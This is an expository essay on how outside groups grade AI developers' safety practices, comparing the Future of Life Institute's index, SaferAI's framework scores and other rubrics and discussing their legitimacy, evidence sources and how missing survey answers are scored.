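# Independent public grading of companies' safety practices: how it is done, whether it is accepted, and what it costs in cooperation

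## What public grading is and the two problems it raises

In public grading, an outside body judges how an organisation behaves and publishes the grade on a fixed scale, such as a letter, a percentage or a tier. City health departments grade restaurant kitchens, rating agencies grade borrowers, and the United States government sorts other governments into tiers by their efforts against human trafficking. Since 2023 outside groups have also graded AI developers, the companies that train and release general-purpose AI models.

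The July 2026 round of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a typical case. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June from public documents and a 35-question survey it had e-mailed to the companies in April. A panel of seven outside experts then assigned the grades. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The institute also graded the four companies that had not answered the survey (xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral).

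All three Fs went to companies that did not answer the institute's survey. These companies may do little safety work and so have little to report, or the panel may have had less evidence and marked them down for the gap. Not answering also lowers a company's score directly, because the institute counts a response as one of its 37 indicators, but the effect is probably small. Z.ai answered and averaged 0.88 on a scale that runs to 4.3, while Alibaba Cloud did not answer and averaged 0.87. An outsider cannot tell from a company's grade which explanation applies, which is one reason to ask whether anybody should accept the grades. The four missing replies also raise the question of how much cooperation a grader loses by publishing them.

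### Grades, rankings, certificates and audits

A grade is a published judgement on a fixed scale. The grader sets the standard, judges the evidence and publishes the result. The graded party is the company, state or other organisation it judges. Most graders break their standard into indicators, which they assess separately, such as whether a company has a published whistleblowing policy.

A ranking only puts the parties in order. Somebody has to come first in a ranking even if all of them are dreadful, whereas on a fixed scale everyone can fail. Order and grade can also move apart over time. OpenAI stood second behind Anthropic both in the winter 2025 edition and in July 2026, but its grade slipped from C+ to C, and a reader who saw only the order would have missed it. (One passage of the institute's report still has C+ for OpenAI, where the table has C.)

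An organisation gets a certificate by applying for one and meeting a stated standard. The public sees which organisations hold certificates, but usually not which ones applied and failed or never applied.

A C+ is not the result of an audit, though a newspaper reader could easily take it for one. An audit examines internal evidence to determine whether an organisation meets a stated standard, whereas the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies claim and has to assume that official reports are truthful. In the trade press, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* describes the grades to business readers as averaged expert assessments and distinguishes them from an independent audit.

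The difference matters a lot for safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers set out how they will identify, assess and limit severe risks from their models. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. A grader who reads a framework learns what the company has promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades all twelve. It acknowledges that a company will score too low if its internal practice is strong but its paperwork is thin, and too high if it ignores its own commitments, and that outsiders can't tell which is the case without an audit. Its example of poor follow-through is xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card (the document in which a developer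 reports a model's test results) after committing in its framework to share evaluation results.

### Who grades, and whether anyone asked

An unsolicited grade is one given without the graded party's request or consent. Restaurant hygiene grades and reports on states' human-rights records are examples. Solicited grades are common in finance, where a company that wants to sell bonds usually asks a rating agency for a rating and pays for it. Answering a grader's questionnaire doesn't amount to consent, since a company may answer because it expects the grade to be published either way and wants the panel to hear its account.

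Graders also differ in what they can do besides publish. A health department has a legal right to enter a restaurant's kitchen. A government that reports on other governments has no right of entry, but it has embassies and can attach consequences to its reports, such as the loss of aid. It also has other dealings with the states it judges. Private graders of AI developers have no right of entry and cannot impose such consequences. They can ask questions, read what is public, and publish the result.

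Four private efforts account for much of this work. The Future of Life Institute grades safety practice as a whole, twice a year. SaferAI, the nonprofit where Stelling and her co-authors did their study, scores only safety frameworks, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project of researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, measures how much developers disclose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers 100 indicators, but a high score is not evidence that a model is safe. AI Lab Watch is a website where Zach Stein-Perlman scores developers on the actions he thinks they should take to avert catastrophe. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, he described it as an unincorporated, unfunded project that he ran alone.

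### From grade to changed behaviour

Public graders want to change how companies behave. The Future of Life Institute says competition may reward profit over safety, so it makes safety practices visible and comparable to put reputational pressure on companies. Bommasani and colleagues, who launched the Stanford index, had a gentler aim in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023): to encourage developers to share more information. Both approaches work in the same four steps. The grader measures, the grader publishes, an audience reacts, and the company changes. A failure at any step is enough to leave the company unchanged.

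The first link requires the measurement to track what people care about. Companies control what they disclose, and the Future of Life Institute admits that this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Stelling and colleagues note that they can check whether a framework describes a process, but not whether the process is any good. A company could score well for defining the level of dangerous capability at which it will act, even if it set that level so high that a dangerous model would not reach it.

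Published grades have to make sense to people who won't read the evidence. When Stein-Perlman released a rebuilt version of his site, he wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't feel great about the numbers and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. A reader asked him to drop the percentages and questioned what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Stein-Perlman defended the numbers as conveying a lot of real information and being better than any substitute he knew of. That may well be right for specialists who click through to the details, but a legislator who sees only the 37% still needs to know what it means. SaferAI at least tries to explain its scores by attaching a written description to each step of its scale, starting from 0% for a criterion that a framework does not mention.

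Then someone whose reaction matters to the company has to respond to the grade. Stelling and colleagues name regulators, investors, civil-society groups and the businesses that build products on top of a model. They also cite research suggesting that companies respond to public evaluation particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their dealings with regulators. Ordinary customers seem less likely to act on AI safety grades than on restaurant grades. A diner who avoids a restaurant with a C in the window protects her own health, but a person who drops a chatbot because its maker has no credible plan for catastrophic risk gets almost none of the benefit, since that risk falls on everybody. She also can't switch to a company with a much better grade when the top grade is a C+.

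Finally, behaving better has to be the easiest way for a company to get a better grade, and often it isn't. Stelling and colleagues concede that public assessment may encourage companies to write strong commitments mainly for their reputation. A company may also stop improving once its ranking is no longer embarrassing. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the Stanford team conjectures that major companies try to avoid particularly low rankings but have little incentive to be highly transparent. The team had been more hopeful in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), which gave the index, in tandem with other interventions, some of the credit for improvements. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, similarly says in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that his own survey is "already having an impact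 in internal discussions". Both claims come from people assessing the influence of their own projects, so they need outside confirmation.

A grade can lead a company to change without public outrage if someone inside the company acts on it. The company can use a detailed grade as a list of things to fix, and competitors cannot easily call a practice impossible once one company has adopted it. Stelling and colleagues count both among the benefits of assessment, and the Future of Life Institute publishes recommendations for each company that it thinks would raise future scores with relatively modest effort. But if change happens this way, it is less clear why the grade had to be public, since the grader could have sent the list privately.

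### Legitimacy

A grader has legitimacy when the parties it grades and the people who use its grades accept that it has standing to judge, follows a fair procedure and grades accurately. A dispute about standing is about whether the grader is entitled to judge anyone. A dispute about procedure is about whether it held every party to the same standard, heard their side and kept its own interests out of the grading. A grade is accurate if it fits the facts.

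A grader can succeed on one of these and fail on another. A city inspector who has legal authority and uses the same checklist in every kitchen may still give an A to a usually dirty kitchen that the owner cleaned that morning. A rival cook who sneaks into kitchens at night and publishes his own grades might get every grade right, but no owner on the street would accept them.

The July index drew different kinds of objections. Axios pointed out that the Future of Life Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that its panel consists of prominent researchers and advocates who share significant concerns about advanced AI. The institute calls its evaluation impartial, but its home page opens with the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and a button marked "Take action". These facts bear on the institute's standing to grade companies, and on its procedure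 to the extent that the panel's prior views shaped the marks, but they don't show that any particular grade is wrong.

Mistral, which got an F, had a different complaint. It told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts, because businesses that use Mistral's open-weight models decide how to tune and deploy them and can add the safety controls their setting requires. This objection challenges the grading standard, and so the accuracy of the grades, because if customers are the right people to install safeguards, the panel should not be grading developers on them. The obvious weakness in this argument is that customers who want no safeguards can leave them out. Still, the panel's credentials do not answer the objection.

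SaferAI's grading has a procedural problem because SaferAI helped write the safety framework of G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, and then scored that framework alongside eleven others. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 of their scores (12 companies times 65 criteria), so readers can check whether G42 was scored too generously. This openness helps a lot with accuracy, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

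Legitimacy is a matter of acceptance, so a grade can be correct and still illegitimate. A company that receives an F has a strong motive to reject it, so its rejection is weak evidence against the grade. A grade can have an effect through publicity only if the audience accepts it. The company's acceptance matters too, because the company holds much of the evidence.

### Cooperation cost

A cooperation cost is information, access or goodwill that a grader, or a body linked to it, loses because it published a grade. A grader loses nothing when a company that would never have answered stays silent, so the four companies that did not answer in July do not automatically count. xAI is the most likely of the four to count, since it had answered the preceding edition, but its reasons are not public. At Stanford, the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024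 to 30% in 2025. Stanford CRFM had also made several indicators stricter, and resentment of past scores is only one possible explanation for the fall.

When grading leads to a loss of cooperation, it matters who is affected. The grader is affected when a company stops answering questions, because the next grade has to rest on less evidence. Sometimes a government's own grading office makes other parts of its work harder. Officials who report on another country's prisons may have colleagues who need that country's airbase or its vote. Something similar could happen with AI if a public institute that tests models at the developers' invitation also began to publish grades, because a developer could withdraw the invitation.

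When a company sees its own documents quoted against it and decides to publish less, the public loses information. This also affects people who never looked at the grade, such as an academic who relied on the company's test results. Graders may hardly notice the loss, so they may give it too little weight when they decide whether to publish a grade.

Grading can also push companies to disclose more. Graders score what they can read, so a company that publishes nothing tends to do badly, and both the Future of Life Institute and the Stanford team give marks for openness itself. A company with a good record therefore has a clear reason to publish, but one with something damaging to report may lose more marks for the contents than it gains for openness, and so do better to keep quiet.

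A grader will find it hard to secure both legitimacy and the cooperation of the companies it grades. A fair grader hears from a company before publishing its grade, so it needs the company's help. If it softens grades to keep companies talking, it may keep getting evidence but lose the trust of readers, who will suspect it of leniency. If it publishes regardless, as the Future of Life Institute did with the four companies that never replied, it has to judge those companies by what they and others chose to make public.

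## Choosing what to grade and by whose standard

Before collecting evidence, a grader has to decide what to grade. A health department could read a restaurant's written hygiene policy, watch the cooks wash their hands, or count the customers who fell ill. A grader of AI developers can likewise grade promises, practices or outcomes. It also needs a standard to judge the companies by, though it has no official authority to set one.

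### Promises, practices and outcomes

Promises are easiest to grade because companies publish them. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on all public documents, but Stelling and colleagues later narrowed the work to safety frameworks. Large companies publish much more than small ones, which could skew the scores. A research paper may also describe something a company did only once. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of dangers to look for. If a company's current framework doesn't mention such a practice, a grader can't tell whether the company still follows it.

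The drawback of grading published documents is that a company can change its grade by editing them. xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the final version of August 2025 omitted them. Grok 4, released the month before, scored above the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. A grader who read only the final framework could lower its grade for vagueness, but would not learn that xAI's model had already exceeded the draft's thresholds.

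Grading a company's practices gets closer to what it does than grading its promises. In its risk-assessment domain, the Future of Life Institute counts tests that developers have run on their current flagship models and leaves out stated commitments. Policy and practice can differ, as they did on whistleblowing, where Meta's written policy scored reasonably well but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. However, outsiders cannot see many practices. The institute does not grade how much companies spend on protecting model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could use to run the model), because they rarely disclose it. A company may also run many tests that all miss the danger.

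Outcomes are a poor guide to catastrophic risk, although they are what the public ultimately cares about. No developer has yet caused the kind of catastrophe these graders fear, so careful and reckless developers have the same record on that measure. Ordinary harms leave more evidence, and the institute's current-harms domain includes benchmark scores and a record of serious incidents. But the institute admits that many of these harms are hard to attribute or to compare across companies. For example, a chatbot with ten times as many users as another will probably have more incidents even if it is no more dangerous to each user.

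### Where the standard comes from

A company can hardly complain when a grader holds it to its own pledges. But if the grader checks only current pledges, a company that has none can't fail, and one that weakens a pledge makes it easier to keep. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold.

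Law has an authority that a private grader lacks, but the law on frontier AI partly holds companies to standards they write themselves. As Stelling and colleagues explain, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, so a developer that promises less can be fined for fewer things. The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, has more detailed requirements, but signing is voluntary and Meta declined. Laws also usually set only a minimum, so a grader who wants to reward companies for going further needs another source for the rest of the standard.

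A grader can take its standard from other high-risk industries. If a company asks why it should appoint an executive responsible for risk, the grader can point to banks and nuclear plants rather than its own opinion. The comparison has limits, because those industries refined their rules over decades by learning from accidents, while AI developers must plan for dangers that have not yet appeared.

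A grader can also use its own view of what is needed, as AI Lab Watch did when it chose its criteria. A grader who believes that all existing rules are inadequate has no other way to express that belief. The Future of Life Institute grades plans for existential safety (preventing AI from causing human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) because it considers such planning a pressing need, although the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address it. However, a company that disagrees with the grader about the danger has a reason to dismiss the grade.

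### Four rubrics

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, proposed seven grading criteria when only four companies had published safety frameworks. Credibility and robustness concern whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it. Feasibility, compliance and empowerment concern whether the company will follow it. Transparency and external scrutiny concern whether outsiders can check both. Graders can use 21 indicators to apply the criteria. Under credibility, for example, they look for a clear causal path from the framework's thresholds and safeguards to lower risk. They grade the framework from A to F on each criterion. To get an A, a framework must have only marginal room for improvement, and the company's effort must clearly match the stakes.

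This standard does not depend on what the industry currently does. Alaga and colleagues accept that the ideal framework might be one under which a company trains no frontier models until it can formally verify their safety. But they concede that many of their criteria are hard to measure objectively, and that a poor grade may not tell a company which commitments to make. The criteria can also conflict. A company that promises very little can easily keep its promises, so it could score well on feasibility and badly on credibility for the same reason. The only grades in the paper are samples for five unnamed frameworks, so it can't show how real companies would have scored.

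SaferAI's rubric is much more specific. Stelling and colleagues use 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted dimensions, and each criterion has a checklist. For one of them, a framework must define a risk tolerance, the maximum risk the company will accept, for every kind of danger it covers. The company could express this as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage, or describe a scenario. Firm wording ("we will") scores higher than discretionary wording ("we may consider"). These are the results for the twelve frameworks:

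| Developer | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
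| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |

A company could object that nobody can reach 100% on a standard borrowed from aviation and nuclear power, and Stelling and colleagues agree that the standard is aspirational. Their better answer is the "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve companies has adopted on each criterion. The peer ceiling is 51% and the median score is 18%, so most of these companies could more than double their scores using only commitments that competitors have already made. For risk analysis and evaluation, however, even the peer ceiling is only 28%, and low scores there may reflect the immaturity of the field as much as any one company's practices.

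The ranking depends on SaferAI's decision to weight the four dimensions equally. If governance is left out and the other three are averaged, OpenAI overtakes Anthropic, 33% to 29%, and G42 falls from third to fifth. Someone who thinks committees and audit arrangements matter less than safeguards could reasonably prefer that ranking. The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its framework, which the company has since replaced, and SaferAI updated its online ratings as recently as July 2026.

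In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed up in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the text, and scored all 16 companies. A company earned a point if it had published evidence by the end of 2024 that it had done what the excerpt describes. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that each company controlled its own score. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%. On securing model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

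Even to grade companies on their own pledges, the researchers had to add a requirement that companies disclose what they had done. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company with excellent security for its model weights could therefore keep its word, disclose nothing, and score zero. It might have a good reason not to disclose, since the details could help thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and defend their choice by noting that the companies made their commitments in public and say they favour transparency.

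They also had to interpret vague wording, because reasonable people could disagree about what it takes to "empower" a trust and safety team. Some pledges were a poor fit for some signatories. For example, companies that largely do not develop models had pledged to secure model weights. Apple had only about five months between signing and the cut-off for evidence. The low scores are good evidence that the public cannot check whether companies kept these commitments, but much weaker evidence that the companies broke them.

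The Future of Life Institute mixes all these approaches. Its Summer 2026 index has 37 indicators in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6) | Tests for dangerous capabilities; how hard testers tried to draw those capabilities out; controlled trials of whether a model helps people do harm; independent review of safety tests; outside testing before release; rewards for finding flaws |
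| Current harms (9) | Four sets of safety benchmarks; protection of safeguards against fine-tuning; watermarking; user privacy; major incidents and the response to them; military use |
| Safety frameworks (4) | Risk identification; risk analysis and evaluation; risk treatment; risk governance |
| Existential safety (4) | Strategy; internal monitoring and control; technical safety research; support for outside research |
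| Governance and accountability (4) | Company structure and mandate; openness of the whistleblowing policy; quality of that policy; reporting culture and track record |
| Information sharing (10) | System prompts; specification of intended model behaviour; reporting to the G7's Hiroshima process; EU Code of Practice; 2024 Seoul commitments; answering the institute's survey; endorsing the 2025 superintelligence statement; incident reporting; openness about extreme risks; positions on safety regulation |

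The institute took the safety-frameworks indicators from SaferAI, but its own panel does the grading. It also gives the panel a guide to relevant provisions of the EU Code and of state laws in California, New York and Illinois, as background rather than a scoring rule. Because the list of indicators is so broad, a company can't get a good grade just by writing a good framework. But companies also have more items to dispute, and a few of these look less like measures of safety than the rest.

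### Three disputed indicators

One of the Future of Life Institute's indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey. The case for counting it is that the answers contain facts an outsider might never learn. OpenAI, for instance, told the institute that it has no written requirement to notify any external body of serious incidents. A company may lose marks for such an admission, so it seems fair to give some credit for candour.

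Filling in the institute's questionnaire does not make a company safer. The answers already count as evidence under other indicators, so a company with good practices benefits from replying even if the reply itself earns no marks. Giving marks for cooperating with the grader can also make people suspect that it is punishing companies that refuse, and the institute's grading sheet defines this indicator without giving a reason for including it. The scorecard already has a row showing who replied, so the institute could keep that row and stop counting the reply towards the grade without readers losing any information.

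Another indicator is endorsement of an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The institute argues that endorsement publicly commits people to restraint, especially when a company's leaders sign. If superintelligence is as dangerous as the signatories fear, a developer's willingness to accept a ban could matter more than its watermarking.

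The statement is a policy proposal, and informed people disagree about it. A chief executive might believe that a ban would be unenforceable and would let less careful developers take the lead. Even if she is wrong, that belief doesn't make her company's testing any worse. Signing also requires little of a company. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, was the only company leader among the nine to sign, yet Z.ai has no published safety framework and got an F for existential safety. Anthropic's leaders did not sign, and it still got the highest grade for information sharing, a B+ against Z.ai's D. So the indicator seems to have had little influence on the result. It still takes away some of the institute's legitimacy, because the institute campaigns on AI policy and is giving companies marks for agreeing with a policy.

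The indicator on military use, which the institute added in 2026, is harder to dismiss. Failures can kill people, and defence contracts may tempt a company to relax its rules. The indicator also lets reviewers check whether companies keep to limits they have announced. The panel had before it press reports linking Anthropic's Claude model to the targeting of a school in Minab, Iran, in a strike that killed many children. Anthropic had neither confirmed nor denied involvement.

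However, many people think that a developer does good by supplying a democratic country's armed forces, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all defend their military work in roughly those terms. The evidence is also uneven, ranging from signed contracts to American allegations that Alibaba and Z.ai deny, and the institute warns reviewers that some claims are contested or unverified. The institute compiled evidence on all nine companies, but its reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, which had lost a Pentagon contract by refusing to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic still got the best grade in the domain, a B-, but a company in its position could fairly ask why the reviewers' comments didn't apply the same test to xAI or Mistral.

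Part of the problem is that the indicator covers both how much military work a company does and what rules and safeguards govern that work. The amount of work counts against a company only if one disapproves of it, whereas supporters and opponents of military work could both want to know about the safeguards. Grading only the safeguards would keep most of the indicator's safety value and avoid most of the political disagreement.

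### Whether one standard fits every developer

Some companies object to the whole standard. Besides complaining that the index penalises open models, Mistral told the news agency AFP that the institute's framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*. The company has long held this position. In 2023, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued in remarks reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog that the EU should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models. As an analogy, he said governments ban malware rather than regulating the programming language C, which criminals can use to write it.

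The objection is strong for some indicators. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on whether they prevent fine-tuning (further training by a customer) from disabling a model's safeguards. A developer that lets anybody download its model has largely given up that control, so it is at a disadvantage however careful it is. Benchmarks that test the model alone also leave out any protections a customer adds.

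The objection has very little force on other indicators. An open release does not stop a company from writing down how it will assess severe risks. Meta's framework covers open release as one of several ways to deploy a model. Mistral agreed to publish a safety framework when it signed the Seoul commitments, but it has not published one. A grader who held Mistral only to its own promises would still have to mark it down. The objection also extends beyond open models. METR notes that the frameworks of NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular domains instead of focusing solely on catastrophe. SaferAI scored them 16% and 8%, which may partly reflect a different view of which risks matter.

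Voluntary safety policies are common in the United States, but Chinese developers work mainly under binding rules, technical standards and draft rules. They must file their algorithms with the authorities, assess the security of a service before launching it, and label generated content. Penalties include fines of up to 5% of turnover and loss of a licence. These companies have less reason to publish their own policies, so a grader who looks for published policies may mistake a difference in legal systems for a difference in safety.

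The institute accepts that a fair comparison is difficult, so it gives reviewers a section explaining how Chinese regulation works, followed by a summary of the relevant rules for each domain. This prevents reviewers from assuming that a company without a published policy is under no constraint. But the objection fails for frontier AI risks. According to the institute, no binding national rule or standard in China explicitly addresses them, so Chinese law can't substitute for a company's missing plan to deal with them. The law does more on incident reporting, since it requires Chinese developers to report unlawful AI-generated content to the authorities, though this duty is not directly tied to catastrophic events.

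The institute's explanation to reviewers doesn't change the indicators. Reviewers still look for a published framework and a public whistleblowing policy, and each decides how much credit to give for legal duties. The institute says that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment, yet it also faults both for "complete passivity" in leaving existential safety to the government. One indicator tracks reports to the G7, even though the grading sheet marks the three Chinese companies as not based in a G7 country. It would be better to specify in advance which legal duties count as equivalent to which voluntary practices, and to ask for evidence that the company complies.

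### One company under each rubric

OpenAI's results show how much a grade can depend on the standard used. The company ranked first or second under all three rubrics applied to named companies, but its scores range from excellent to poor. Changes at the company may account for some of the gap, since the evidence dates from different times. But they probably don't explain why OpenAI's safety framework got 33% from SaferAI and a C+ from the Future of Life Institute's panel. OpenAI last updated the framework in April 2025, so both graders presumably read the same text, and they judged it under the same four headings.

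The rankings of other companies vary more between graders. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release. AI Lab Watch, which grades much more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

| Rubric | What the grader judges | Main source of the standard | OpenAI's result |
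|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and colleagues | Safety frameworks | The graders' view of what the stakes require | None; sample grades for unnamed frameworks only |
| Wang and colleagues | Published evidence of keeping pledges | The companies' commitments to the White House | 83.3%, first of 16 |
| Stelling and colleagues | Safety frameworks | Risk management in other high-risk industries | 33%, second of 12 |
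| Future of Life Institute, safety-frameworks domain | Safety frameworks | SaferAI's indicators, with the panel's own judgement | C+, second of 9 |
| Future of Life Institute, overall | Promises, practices and outcomes | A mixture, including the institute's own view | C, second of 9 |

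## Getting evidence that the graded party controls

Companies hold most of the information a private grader wants, and the grader has no right to see it. It has to rely on what the companies publish, what they agree to reveal, and what other people find out about them.

### What outsiders can learn

Companies' own documents make up most of the Future of Life Institute's evidence. Its staff read system cards (also called model cards), research papers, policies and blog posts, along with interviews and testimony by company leaders. They don't need a company's permission to read what it has published. These documents are good evidence of what a company has promised and which results it is willing to report, but an outsider can't see what it left out. For example, Google DeepMind told the institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing it, and that the model card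 summary didn't mention them. A grader who read only the summary could easily have assumed that the company released exactly the model it tested.

Outsiders can also run a safety benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, on any model they can use. This helps most with companies that disclose little. Alibaba Cloud didn't answer the institute's survey, but its benchmark results were better than reviewers expected, and it got its best grade, a C-, in the domain that includes those results. But benchmarks test the model, so they provide little evidence about how the company makes decisions. The institute treats good benchmark results as a minimum.

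Journalists can uncover practices that a company would rather hide, and can do so without its consent. But famous companies attract more reporters than obscure ones, so a lack of bad press is weak evidence of good conduct. News stories may also repeat unproven allegations. The institute's reviewers considered wrongful-death lawsuits involving OpenAI's and Google's chatbots, and a lawsuit gives one side's account.

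Whistleblowers know things that reporters and benchmark testers can't find out, but a grader can't count on one coming forward before its deadline. An employee may also see only one team's work, and the company still has some control over what she reveals. OpenAI told the institute that its confidentiality clauses could affect some public disclosures, although the clauses make exceptions for reports to regulators or within the company.

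A grader can get survey answers or access to unreleased models and internal records only if the company agrees. Access can settle questions that documents leave open, but companies often attach conditions. Outside evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish results from tests done before a model's release, though they can freely publish results from their own tests of the released model. Google DeepMind has the final say over what its model cards report about outside tests. So a model card's account of an "external evaluation" may be the company's summary of what the evaluator found.

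### The Future of Life Institute's procedure

The institute e-mailed its Summer 2026 survey to companies on 20 April, about six weeks before it finished its desk research. The 35 questions fall into four parts and concentrate on matters that companies rarely disclose:

| Part | Questions | What the institute asks |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing policies | 16 | Who can report a concern, about what and to whom; whether reports can be anonymous; who investigates; what protects the person from retaliation |
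| Outside testing before release | 7 | Who tested the model; their ties to the company; how much access and time they had; whether they could publish |
| Internal deployment | 3 | Whether outside tests came before or after wide use inside the company; what testing and safeguards internal use requires |
| Safety practices, frameworks and teams | 9 | Whether the company released the version it tested; who works on safety; when it would notify authorities; how it would handle an emergency |

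Most questions are multiple choice, with room for comments. Companies may skip any of them, and the institute asks them not to include confidential information because it publishes all the replies. Publication lets outsiders challenge an answer, but it also prevents the survey from collecting anything a company wants to keep secret. Even a company that replies may leave much of the form blank. Google DeepMind and Z.ai said that their whistleblowing policies hadn't changed since the previous year, which let them skip the rest of that section.

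Ticked boxes can make a company's policy look weaker or stronger than it is. When the institute asked which forms of retaliation its policy explicitly prohibits, OpenAI objected to the wording. It replied that its policy forbids retaliation in general and that, under established law, this covers dismissal, demotion and pay cuts. A reviewer who only counted boxes could have marked OpenAI down for how its policy was drafted. On another question, about protection for employees who go to outsiders such as regulators, journalists or civil-society groups, OpenAI chose the most generous answer, but in its note it mentioned only disclosures to government agencies that enforce the law. Reviewers can check OpenAI's answers against its public policy, but they have less to check Meta's against because Meta publishes only a summary.

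The institute's staff then compiled a grading sheet for each of the six domains. They explained what each indicator covers and why it matters, and listed the evidence on each company with survey answers highlighted. A reply could add a lot to a company's entry. Under internal monitoring, the staff wrote only one line for Mistral, that the institute had found no public plan. They wrote the same line for Z.ai, but added the company's survey answer that it logs all internal use for at least 30 days, looks for abnormal activity and monitors suspicious outputs live. That answer gave reviewers something to assess, but both companies still got an F for existential safety.

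They could not know whether it was true, because the institute has to take companies at their word. It calls this a significant limitation given the stakes. A company that exaggerates can therefore get a better grade than one that answers frankly. OpenAI, for instance, disclosed that many of its own teams had access to the model before outside testers finished their work. The institute published this as a weakness and recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use beforehand. That was reasonable, but it might lead a rival's lawyers to advise leaving the question blank.

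### Scoring a blank

A grader can score a blank as zero, leave the item out of the average, or use whatever the public record contains. Suppose that a company scores 3 out of 4 on each of three indicators and doesn't answer questions about the fourth, the quality of its whistleblowing policy. Its public code of conduct summarises the policy, and the grader thinks the summary is worth a 2. On the institute's scale, where 2.0 is a C and 3.0 is a B, the company's grade would depend on the rule:

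| Treatment of the missing answer | Calculation | Average | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score it as zero | (3 + 3 + 3 + 0) / 4 | 2.25 | C |
| Score it from the public record | (3 + 3 + 3 + 2) / 4 | 2.75 | B- |
| Leave it out | (3 + 3 + 3) / 3 | 3.00 | B |

The company's actual policy is the same in each row. If that policy were poor and earned only a 1, publishing it would give the company an average of 2.5. The company would then gain by answering if the grader scores blanks as zero, and lose by answering under either of the other rules. Scoring blanks as zero gives every company a reason to answer, but the score is inaccurate whenever an undisclosed practice is any good. Leaving blanks out lets a company hide its worst practices without lowering its score. Scoring from the public record is usually fairest, although it favours companies that publish polished summaries.

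How a grader should score missing information depends on what the indicator measures. A company that discloses nothing should get a zero for transparency, because that indicator measures disclosure. If the indicator measures the quality of a safeguard and the company discloses nothing, a zero would rate the safeguard as poor when the grader doesn't know how good it is. SaferAI can score a missing provision at 0% without this problem because it grades only the text of safety frameworks.

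The Future of Life Institute sets no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer decides how much missing evidence should count. The reviewers disagreed about governance at companies that disclose little. Some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. All three companies got an F. The lack of reported cases could mean that these companies treat critics well, that employees are afraid to speak, or that no journalist has looked. The institute could at least show this uncertainty by publishing, next to each grade, the number of indicators for which it had substantial evidence.

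### Whether silence is bad news

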